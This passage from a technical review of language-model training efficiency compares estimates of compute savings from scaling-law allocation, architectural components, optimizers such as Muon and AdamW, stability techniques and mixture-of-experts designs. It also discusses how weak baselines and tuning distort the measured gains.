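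Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting. They assumed Hoffmann's formula was true, simulated training curves for models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters as Kaplan did. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the vocabulary tables. Porian and colleagues reply that this explains the adjusted 0.73 but not the raw 0.88, because it leaves out the warmup problem. Both teams agree that parameter counting mattered a great deal and that learning-rate decay did not.

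Hoffmann's result seems less fragile. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts behind it and found that the main conclusions held under sizable changes. The result was most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as omitting a vocabulary table from the count.

### Whether small runs could have exposed it

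Porian and colleagues worked at roughly Kaplan's scale, with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters and budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOPs. All the runs for one estimate of the exponent took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, and the tuning took another 2 × 10^20. Together that is about 0.1% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Their final fit, extrapolated across more than four orders of magnitude of compute, predicted the best model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

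Compute was therefore not the obstacle. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction came only in 2022 because the error mattered little until runs were huge, and because exposing it took a very expensive set of massive runs. Porian's costs contradict the second reason, but the table of M(C) supports the first. Near 10^19 FLOPs the two rules recommend almost the same model, and at 10^20 the wrong rule wastes less than a fifth of the compute. This also made the error hard to notice, since a researcher who trained one model by each rule at those budgets would have seen almost no difference.

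The error shows up in how the best model size grows with the compute budget. Over Porian's range of compute budgets, the best size would grow about 260-fold with an exponent of 0.73 and 45-fold with an exponent of 0.5. These two growth rates are easy to tell apart, provided the small runs are free of faults.

Porian and colleagues also knew which answer they were trying to reach. A researcher in 2020 who counted the output layer and saw the exponent fall from 0.86 to 0.70 might well have stopped there because the result agreed with Kaplan's 0.73.

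Still, the 2020 paper contained clues. Porian and colleagues point out that, in Kaplan's own plots, the best run at many budgets ended during warmup or soon after. Kaplan and colleagues also reported a contradiction. Their rule added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss that amount of data allowed. They expected this to happen at around 10^24 FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their scaling laws would break down by then. They speculated that this point might also be where Transformers had learned all they could from text. A rule that allots too little data would also produce this contradiction.

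### How closely developers followed Kaplan's rule

M(C) describes a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and nobody knows how many developers did. Porian and colleagues say that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, while Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe behind many models is unclear.

The best-known models of the period were smaller than they would have been under the rule. For Gopher's budget, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, so Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was closer to the best allocation. M(C) at that budget is 14, but the loss formula with Gopher's actual size and data gives a waste factor of about 4, or 2 with the refitted constants. The refitted constants give about 1.7 for GPT-3 and 3 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. These figures are rough because the models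 used different training data. They suggest that Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.7 for the 2023 frontier, at a much smaller budget than any of these, is too high.

### Deliberate overtraining

Compute-optimal training leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Inference takes about 2N FLOPs per token, so a smaller model needs less compute for each token. By the refitted formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30% more compute, but the smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens at inference.

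Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models had about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and in a mixture-of-experts model they are only a fraction of the total.

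Epoch AI also lists the ratio of training tokens to parameters for individual models. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had 214 tokens per parameter, while Llama 3.1 405B had 39. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from July 2025, had 484 per active parameter but 16 per total parameter, so whether it counts as overtrained depends on which ratio is used. Zhipu AI's GLM-5, from February 2026, had about 710 per active parameter and 38 per total parameter.

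The refitted formula implies that training an ordinary model at 20 times the recommended ratio takes about 2.2 times as much compute as training a compute-optimal model to the same loss. Gopher's training wasted a similar proportion, but here developers accept the extra training compute to save compute later. A CEG based only on training compute would show the change as a loss of efficiency.

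## Normalization, position encoding, activation functions and optimizers: gains that stay constant or shrink

Most other changes since 2017 have been smaller improvements than the Transformer and the compute-optimal allocation rule. Developers have replaced individual parts of the Transformer, which gave modest savings that seem to depend little on scale. They have also changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, but researchers disagree about whether the savings from newer optimizers shrink as models grow.

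### What the components do

A Transformer layer takes a vector x for each token, computes an update F(x) and adds the two together. Normalization rescales vectors to a standard size, which keeps them from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers. The original Transformer normalized after the addition, and current ones normalize only the input to the update:

Post-normalization: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

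Pre-normalization: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

Attention scores alone carry little information about word order. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector to mark its position. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their product depends on the distance between the two tokens.

Each layer also contains a small network with a nonlinear activation function between its matrix multiplications. GeLU lets large positive numbers through and pushes negative ones towards zero. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, so that one gates the other.

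The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. AdamW, the standard choice for about a decade, also divides by the typical size of the parameter's recent gradients:

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate η rises and falls over the run according to a schedule. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero with strength λ.

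### Gains from single components

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

| Change | CEG |
| --- | --- |
| Post-normalization to pre-normalization | 1.87 |
| SGD to AdamW | 1.67 |
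| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These values depend on the set-up. Other estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7, and Gundlach and colleagues, who trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, expect the gain to change with sequence length.

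The SGD result applies only to small batches. Gundlach and colleagues used 64 sequences per batch and found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens. Below that limit, SGD and AdamW had almost the same scaling exponent. But large runs use batches of millions of tokens, so AdamW's efficiency gain for a frontier developer is probably far larger than 1.67x.

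### Why the gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues found that these gains were not independent, so multiplying them overstates the combined gain. They built an old-style Transformer with GeLU, sinusoidal encoding, post-normalization with LayerNorm, and an older learning-rate schedule. The separate gains from modernizing these four components multiply to 3.55, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one.

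They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform far worse than it did in the original Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. The result of such a test therefore reflects the mismatch as well as the old engine's own weakness.

If two changes are useless separately but double efficiency together, reverting either one in the finished system loses the whole doubling. Each change then appears to be worth a factor of 2, and multiplying the two gives 4, although the true combined gain is 2. Adding either one alone to the old system would show no gain. If the two changes instead solve the same problem, reverting one reduces efficiency only slightly because the other still solves it, so multiplying the two measured gains gives too low a total.

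Tuning can have the same effect as a mismatch. Each model with a reverted component used a learning rate searched over a narrow range and other settings chosen for the modern design. The old-style Transformer had its own, wider learning-rate search.

The interaction may also be weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 1.33 figure comes from scaling laws fitted to many model sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues got 2.7 when they compared individual training curves. The separate gains were measured at a single model size, so 2.7 is arguably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55. The combined gain is still smaller than the product of the separate gains, but by about a quarter instead of almost two thirds.

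### Whether old and new Transformers scale differently

The fitted scaling law for the old-style Transformer is

L = 1.9 + 74.9 · C^(−0.089)

compared with a coefficient of 86.2 and an exponent of 0.093 for the modern one. The same algebra as for the LSTM gives a CEG function of about C^0.043/4.5. The gap of 0.004 between the exponents therefore makes the gain grow by about 10% for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 90% for the switch from LSTMs. If the gain is 1.33 at a loss of 5.3, it would reach about 2.6 at the 2023 frontier, seven orders of magnitude further on.

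Rounding does not remove the gap between the exponents, which could be from 0.003 to 0.005, and the confidence intervals on both exponents are narrower than the rounding. But rounding makes the size of the gain very uncertain. The printed formulas give a gain of 2.0 at the 2023 frontier, and with the coefficients held fixed, rounding in the exponents allows anything from 1.1 to 3.4. At a loss of 5.3, the formulas give 0.98, or no gain, whereas the paper reports 1.33.

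The confidence intervals also reflect only the scatter of points around each line, and Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning and data to matter more than this scatter. Using the same tokenizer, Porian and colleagues found exponents that span a range more than three times as wide as the gap. The two measurements of the combined gain, 1.33 and 2.7, differ by as much as the gap would add over seven orders of magnitude. The experiment rules out anything like the LSTM's divergence, but its results fit both a constant gain and one that slowly doubles.

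It is also weaker evidence about the individual components. Gundlach and colleagues infer that none of them changes the exponent much, because all four together barely change it. That is likely, but one component could have steepened the line and offset another that flattened it.

### Muon and the shrinking speedup

Since 2024, the main alternative to AdamW has been Muon. AdamW treats each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, whose singular value decomposition is UΣV^T, where Σ contains the strength of M in each of a set of independent directions. Muon then updates the weights with UV^T, so the weakest directions in M receive as large an update as the strongest. A related method, SOAP, rotates the gradient so that its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the result back.

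Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, reported that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much smaller gain. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of data. For models with up to 520 million parameters, they tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. They then calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match the loss of each other optimizer at the same model size.

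No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. Muon, SOAP and other methods that work on whole matrices came close to that at 130 million parameters, but at 1.2 billion Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as efficient, and Muon's lower loss did not improve benchmark results. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that Muon's loss curve would cross AdamW's, making Muon slightly worse at 7 billion parameters with the compute-optimal amount of data.

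At a fixed model size, the advantage of the matrix methods grew with the amount of training data. A gain can therefore shrink along one dimension of scale and grow along another.

### How an under-tuned baseline creates a gain

Wen and colleagues attribute many earlier claims of twofold speedups to weak baselines. Several papers had compared a new optimizer with AdamW using the GPT-3 training recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new optimizer but kept the original recipe for AdamW could therefore have reported a twofold speedup for a method no better than AdamW.

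Different optimizers need different settings, so giving both methods the same ones doesn't solve the problem. Lion, which uses only the sign of each update, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing runs before they finish can also mislead, because the ranking can change several times as the learning rate falls.

Poor tuning can even reverse the apparent trend with scale. Xin (2026, *Tune the Baseline First*) examined a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both methods used the same settings, this version had a CEG of 1.52 over ordinary Muon on a model with 1.9 million active parameters. But the shared weight decay was too strong for both methods, and the new version applied only 73% as much in total, which happened to bring it closer to the best value. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each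 method, the CEG fell to 1.03.

Xin repeated a simpler form of the tuning at three sizes. The table gives the new version's advantage in bits per byte, a measure of loss that does not depend on the tokenizer:

| Active parameters | Advantage with shared settings | Advantage after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 |

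With shared settings, the gain appears to shrink as models get larger, because the shared weight decay happens to suit larger models better. After tuning, the gain increases with model size, though this is tentative because Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes and some of the best values fell outside the range tested. Still, the shared-settings column clearly reflects the tuning error more than the method's effect.

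### Whether Muon's decline is also a tuning effect

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that tuning also explains Muon's shrinking gains. Searching for the best settings at large sizes takes too much compute, so developers tune a small model and apply a rule to adjust the settings as the model grows. The best rule depends on the optimizer. AdamW's learning rate should be inversely proportional to a layer's width. Muon already controls the overall strength of each update, so its learning rate for most layers should stay the same as width grows. If a developer applied AdamW's rule to Muon, the learning rate would fall further below its best value as the model grew.

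Qiu and colleagues compared optimizers at four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled each optimizer's learning rate by its own rule and reduced weight decay with width, Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method all kept a gain of about 1.4 over AdamW. When Muon used AdamW's learning-rate rule, its gain fell below 1.1 at the largest size. A small error is enough to cause such a drop, because they calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

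This does not fully explain the earlier result, because Wen and colleagues fitted a separate trend to each optimizer's best settings instead of using AdamW's rule for Muon. They extrapolated these trends to 1.2 billion parameters but checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have been further from its best settings. The two teams also used different batch sizes, and Qiu and colleagues trained only with 20 tokens per parameter.

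Fitting a scaling law to each optimizer might seem the obvious way to settle the matter. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tried this with more than 250 runs on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fits were unstable, because very different exponents and coefficients described the same runs almost equally well. They gave an irreducible loss of 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, although this quantity should depend only on the text. Volkova and colleagues proposed a law in which all optimizers share the same exponents:

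L = E + A₁/(ρ_N·N)^p + A₂/(ρ_D·D)^q

Switching from AdamW to another optimizer is then equivalent to multiplying the model size by ρ_N and the data by ρ_D. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the CEG is ρ_N·ρ_D at every budget. This law gave more stable fits and better extrapolations, but it assumes a constant gain, so it can't show that the gain is constant. It could explain why Muon's advantage grew with longer training at a fixed model size. If Muon makes a model behave as though it were larger, AdamW needs more and more extra data to compensate. The law does not readily explain a fall from 1.4 to 1.1 as models grow.

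A theoretical model in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) suggests that Muon's advantage over AdamW grows with model size. Ramani and Jain simulated a network in which only the last layer learns. With data meant to resemble language, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.31 for a simplified Muon and 0.16 for a simplified AdamW. But every model trained for the same 2,000 steps, so part of the difference may exist because the slower method had made less progress by then. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that their model doesn't explain the decline that Wen and colleagues found.

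### Evidence from large runs

In the largest of these comparisons, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 and 8 billion active parameters. Each used about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly 35 times the compute of the largest run by Wen and colleagues. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both models. With equal batch sizes, the smaller model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when trained with Muon and 54.5% when trained with AdamW. The larger model did better in coding with Muon but worse in mathematics.

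Muon therefore still helps well beyond the size at which Wen and colleagues expected it to fall behind, but this does not fully refute their prediction. They made it for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while the NVIDIA models were trained on at least 125 per active parameter, and longer training favoured matrix methods in Wen and colleagues' own experiments. Khona and colleagues also did not convert the difference in loss into compute, so their results are consistent with a gain of 1.1 as well as 1.4.

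Batch size may matter more than model size for an optimizer's gains. Developers use larger batches in large runs to spread the work over more GPUs. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP remained efficient with up to 100 million tokens per batch. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) measured the effect at smaller scale. At the batch size that gave AdamW its lowest loss, AdamW used about 1.8 times as much compute as Muon would need, on its best scaling curve, to reach the same loss. With batches of 2 million tokens, the ratio was about 12, though this figure relies on extrapolating Muon's curve. Muon also loses efficiency with large batches, but less than AdamW does. A gain that is constant or shrinking at a fixed batch size could therefore grow in practice, because batches grow with budgets.

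The ranking can change again with very small batches. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), two modified versions of AdamW outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues suggest this was mainly because the most carefully tuned tests used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, where averaging out noise matters most.

Muon also has an overhead that changes with scale and that FLOP counts leave out. It approximates UV^T with repeated matrix multiplications, which Qiu and colleagues did not count in their gain of 1.4. In the small models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), this step took more than half the training time, and AdamW beat Muon on language when the two were compared by wall-clock time. Wen and colleagues put the overhead at under 10% with a good implementation. According to *Dion3* (2026), the overhead stayed manageable in Moonshot's trillion-parameter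 model partly because the model has many small experts, so most of its matrices are small.

A lower pretraining loss may not carry over to the finished model either. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. Pretraining loss alone would not show this reversal, which larger models reached at lower ratios of tokens to parameters.

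### Changes that keep large runs stable

Some changes barely improve efficiency in a small run but prevent a large one from failing. Attention weights depend on exp(q·k/√d), where q and k are the query and key vectors and d is their dimension. If these vectors keep growing during training, their dot products become so large that nearly all the weight falls on a single token, and the loss can suddenly jump or diverge. QK-normalization rescales the queries and keys before multiplying them, so their growth no longer directly affects the attention weights.

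In a small model with an ordinary learning rate, the query-key products may never become large enough to destabilize training. An ablation would then give QK-normalization a CEG of about 1. At a budget where the model without it diverges, the CEG is undefined, because that model never reaches the target loss. A lower learning rate might prevent the divergence, in which case the gain is the extra compute that slower learning requires.

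Small experiments can reveal this benefit if they measure the range of learning rates at which a model trains successfully. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate, and showed that QK-normalization fixed it there too. With QK-normalization, a model of 1.2 billion parameters could train at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal values. A standard efficiency test can miss this benefit because it reports only the loss at the best learning rate, where models with and without QK-normalization may do equally well.

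Muon makes such safeguards more important. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a large mixture-of-experts model, describes how attention scores grew under Muon and how QK-Clip controlled them by rescaling the weights after an update. Moonshot had used the same technique for Kimi K2, which trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Muon's matrix approximation may also need to be more accurate at larger scales. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) predicts that the usual number of approximation steps will be too few for some late layers in frontier models.

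To save computation, the standard version of the SOAP optimizer recalculates its rotation only every ten steps or so and leaves out the newest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that this caused temporary oscillations in a model with 621 million parameters, from which training recovered. In a model with 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Recalculating the rotation at every step with the current gradient removed the spikes. A researcher who had only the smaller model could reasonably have kept the standard version.

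## Mixture-of-experts models: conflicting measurements of one gain

An ordinary Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of them, often a few percent. *MoRE* (2026) describes MoE as the dominant design for frontier models. Estimates of how much training compute it saves range from a factor of 2 to more than 40, and researchers disagree about whether the saving grows or shrinks in larger runs.

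### How the layer works

Each layer of an ordinary, or "dense", Transformer has a feedforward network that processes every token. An MoE layer replaces it with many separate networks, the experts, and a small router that chooses among them. For a token with vector x:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into weights g_i that sum to 1.
2. The router selects the k experts with the highest weights.
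3. Each selected expert computes an output f_i(x), while the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds the selected outputs together, each multiplied by its weight:

output = Σ g_i · f_i(x)

The multiplication in the last step lets the router learn. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the selection provides no gradient. But the weights change smoothly with the scores, and the loss changes with the weights.

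In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained such a model, Ling-mini-beta. In each MoE layer, the router selects 12 of 384 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so training takes about 6 × 0.85 billion FLOPs per token, the same as for a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters. But Ling-mini-beta has about 20 times as many parameters in which to store what it learns.

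Those extra parameters seem to be the source of the benefit. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) split a dense feedforward network into smaller networks and kept all of them active. The split added no parameters, and it made the models worse.

Routers left to themselves tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn almost nothing. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss:

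penalty ∝ E · Σ F_i · P_i

Here E is the number of experts, F_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average weight the router gives it. The sum times E is 1 when the load is even and approaches E when one expert receives nearly all the tokens and router weight. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can accept, and surplus tokens skip the layer.

Even with perfect balance, each expert learns from only part of the data. If the router sends each token to one of 64 experts, each expert trains on a sixty-fourth of the tokens. This matters when researchers compare MoE and dense models trained on the same amount of text.

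### Four estimates of the gain

Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE models, because routing and load balancing are difficult to implement and measure at small scale. They assumed a constant gain of 2, based on earlier comparisons. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the same figure but discusses raising it to 3 for well-optimized models such as DeepSeek-V3.

The other three estimates come from scaling experiments. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) found that the gain faded as models grew. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimated a gain of 20 for an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOPs, rising to more than 40 above 10^25. Tian and colleagues estimated a gain of just over 7 at 10^22 FLOPs.

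| Source | Share of experts active | Training data | Gain | Change per tenfold increase in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Varies | Varies | 2 | None (assumed) |
| Clark and colleagues | 1 in 64 | 130 billion tokens for every model | 4.6 at 8 × 10^19, 2.1 at 8 × 10^21 | Falls by about a third |
| Tian and colleagues | 3.1% | Grows with the budget | 4.6 at 10^20, 7.2 at 10^22 | Rises by 26% |
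| Krajewski and colleagues | 1 in 64 | Grows with the budget | 20 at 10^20, over 40 at 10^25 | Rises by about 15% |

The figures for Clark and colleagues follow from their "effective parameter count", the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. For 64 experts and their best router, the published coefficients give

log N_eff = 0.834 · log N + 1.99

where N is the number of active parameters and the logarithms are to base 10. A model with 10 billion active parameters then performs like a dense one with 21 billion. Both would train on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of sizes is also the ratio of compute.

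Tian and colleagues fitted the gain directly:

gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C − 0.117·log G + 0.0167·(log G)²)

Â is the share of experts active plus about 0.016, and G is larger when experts are smaller. The formula reproduces the published figure of 7 if log C is to base 10 and log G is to base 2. With 3.1% of experts active and a G of 12, the formula gives 2.9 at 10^18 FLOPs, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22.

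Clark's and Tian's formulas therefore agree near 10^20 FLOPs, but Clark's gives the larger gain below that budget and the smaller gain above it. Even the estimates that rise with compute rise slowly compared with the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, which grew by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute budget.

### How well the large-scale figures hold up

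Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters, or about 86 million active ones. No MoE run could have used much more than 7 × 10^19 FLOPs, so the gain of 40 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. It also relies on an irreducible loss of only 0.47. The fitted law predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, below the usual estimates of irreducible loss (about 1.7 to 2.0). Differences in tokenizer and text may explain some of this gap. But the printed coefficients also give a gain of about 28 at that budget instead of 40, so the gain could easily grow more slowly than the headline figures imply.

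Tian and colleagues have better evidence at large scale. They fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, where it gives a gain of about 5. They then tested it by training two larger models, the MoE model Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, 7.2 times as many as Ling-mini-beta, and the final losses were within about 0.01 of each other.

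By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a loss difference of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to a difference of roughly 20% in compute. The test therefore favours a gain that had grown to about 7 over one that had stayed at 5. But it compared only one pair of models, and neither had the best split between model size and training data for its compute budget.

Despite their similar losses, the two models also performed differently on some tasks. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. *MoRE* cites earlier evidence that MoE layers help most with memorization and factual recall. A sevenfold efficiency gain measured by loss may therefore be much smaller when measured on some kinds of reasoning.

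### Fixed or growing training data

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which is 1,300 tokens per active parameter for a model with 100 million active parameters. They estimated that the benefit of their best router would vanish at 937 billion active parameters, where the same data amounts to 0.14 tokens per parameter. Nobody would choose to train a model that size on so little text. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the variables in five earlier MoE scaling laws, and only Clark's has no term for the amount of data. Clark and colleagues expected that with more training tokens, the benefit would last to larger model sizes.

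Too little data probably hurts MoE models more than dense ones. Tian and colleagues found that at 10^22 FLOPs the compute-optimal MoE model trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the compute-optimal dense model. Ling-mini-beta also learned more slowly than its dense counterpart at first and caught up later.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of data more directly, in a study of more than 2,000 runs. MoE models with 10 and 20 million active parameters performed worse than dense models in every configuration, while from 50 million upward even poorly configured MoE models often outperformed dense ones. When they trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million. Which design was better therefore depended on the amount of training as well as model size.

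Training a model with 20 million active parameters at 20 tokens per parameter takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOPs. A researcher limited to that much compute would have had good reason to reject MoE models.

Krajewski and colleagues also attribute Clark's result to fixed data. They argue that if models grow while the data stays the same, both mixture-of-experts and dense models end up so undertrained that the dense one performs better. But with 130 billion tokens and full-size experts, their own fitted laws give a gain that rises from about 7 at 100 million active parameters to 21 at 10 billion, whereas Clark's gain falls from 4.6 to 2.1 over the same range. Either the laws fail outside the small models used to fit them, or something besides fixed data contributed to the decline.

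Router quality is one possible explanation for the conflicting measurements. Using the same data for each router, Clark and colleagues estimated that the gain would disappear at 937 billion parameters with a learned router that forces an even load across experts, but at only 85 billion with one trained by reinforcement learning and 83 billion with a fixed rule based on the token's identity.

### Sparsity, expert size and tuning

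The gain also depends on the model's sparsity, meaning how small a share of its experts is active. For a model with a quarter of its experts active and a G of 2, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of only 2.1 at 10^22 FLOPs. That gain grows by 11% for every tenfold increase in compute, against 26% for the sparser model. So an estimate of 2 may be about right for a moderately sparse model, and the growth could easily be missed in a study of such models. DeepSeekMoE, an early model with small experts, activated 2.8 of its 16 billion parameters and matched a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5.

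Recent studies mostly agree that sparser models do better at equal compute. Tian and colleagues got the lowest loss with 0.8% of experts active, the smallest share they tried. Li and colleagues saw improvement as the ratio of total to active expert parameters rose, up to a ratio of 128. The fitted law in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) predicts a lower loss with eight experts than with one at 5 × 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs.

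There is less agreement about expert size. Clark and colleagues used experts as large as the feedforward network they replaced. Krajewski and colleagues calculated that the best experts are an eighth of that size at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and a sixty-fourth at 6 × 10^24. Li and colleagues also found that larger models do best with relatively smaller experts. If the best relative size does shrink with scale, an experiment that keeps it fixed puts its larger MoE models at a growing disadvantage and understates how fast the gain rises. Tian and colleagues, however, found that the best relative size hardly changed with compute.

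These choices do little to explain why Krajewski's gain at 10^20 FLOPs is more than four times Tian's. Using Krajewski's sparsity and expert size in Tian's formula raises its estimate only from 4.6 to about 5.5. Tuning may matter more. According to Tian and colleagues, Krajewski's team used the same training settings throughout, while Tian's team adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each budget. In Krajewski's dense fit, loss falls so slowly with compute that an 8% error in the dense models' reducible loss would account for the remaining difference. Part of Krajewski's large gain may therefore come from a weak baseline, as with Muon.

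### Equal compute, equal memory or equal time

All these estimates compare training FLOPs without limiting the MoE model's total parameters, so they leave out the extra memory it needs. Ling-mini-beta must store nearly three times as many parameters as the dense model it matched.

A stricter comparison gives both designs the same total parameters as well as the same compute. The MoE model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can train on more data with the same compute. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed MoE model can still outperform the dense one. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for limited memory. If both models must also train on the same amount of data, the MoE model can't use its saved compute this way.

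MoE models rank differently when they are compared by training time instead of FLOPs. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon fitted a scaling law to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only FLOPs, the sparsest model they considered, with 98.5% of its parameters inactive for each token, always had the lowest predicted loss. But sparse models spend more time moving tokens between GPUs and launching many small calculations, so they complete fewer useful FLOPs per hour.

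For a cluster of four GPU servers running for five days, Sarkar and colleagues predicted that a less sparse model would reach a loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one. In training runs with models of up to 250 billion total parameters, they confirmed that the ranking flips when they count hardware time instead of FLOPs. *MoRE* also describes a limit: as the number of experts grows, routing starts to require more computation than the experts themselves. The gain in training time may therefore grow more slowly than the gain in FLOPs, or stop growing.

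### Reclassifying the gain

Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues were wrong to treat MoE as scale-independent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total progress by 2023 at a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from changes they classify as scale-dependent. The remaining changes amount to a factor of 2.6, including a factor of 2 from MoE. Reclassifying MoE as scale-dependent raises the scale-dependent share to about 97%.

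The share hardly changes with the size of the gain. At the 2023 frontier, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 7.4, which would raise the total to about 12,400 and leave the share at 97%. Krajewski and colleagues' estimates imply a gain of about 27 and a total of 45,000, twice the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. Both totals assume that developers in 2023 were already using sparse designs, which mostly came later. They also assume that the gains multiply, and Gundlach and colleagues' ablations suggest that they don't fully do so.

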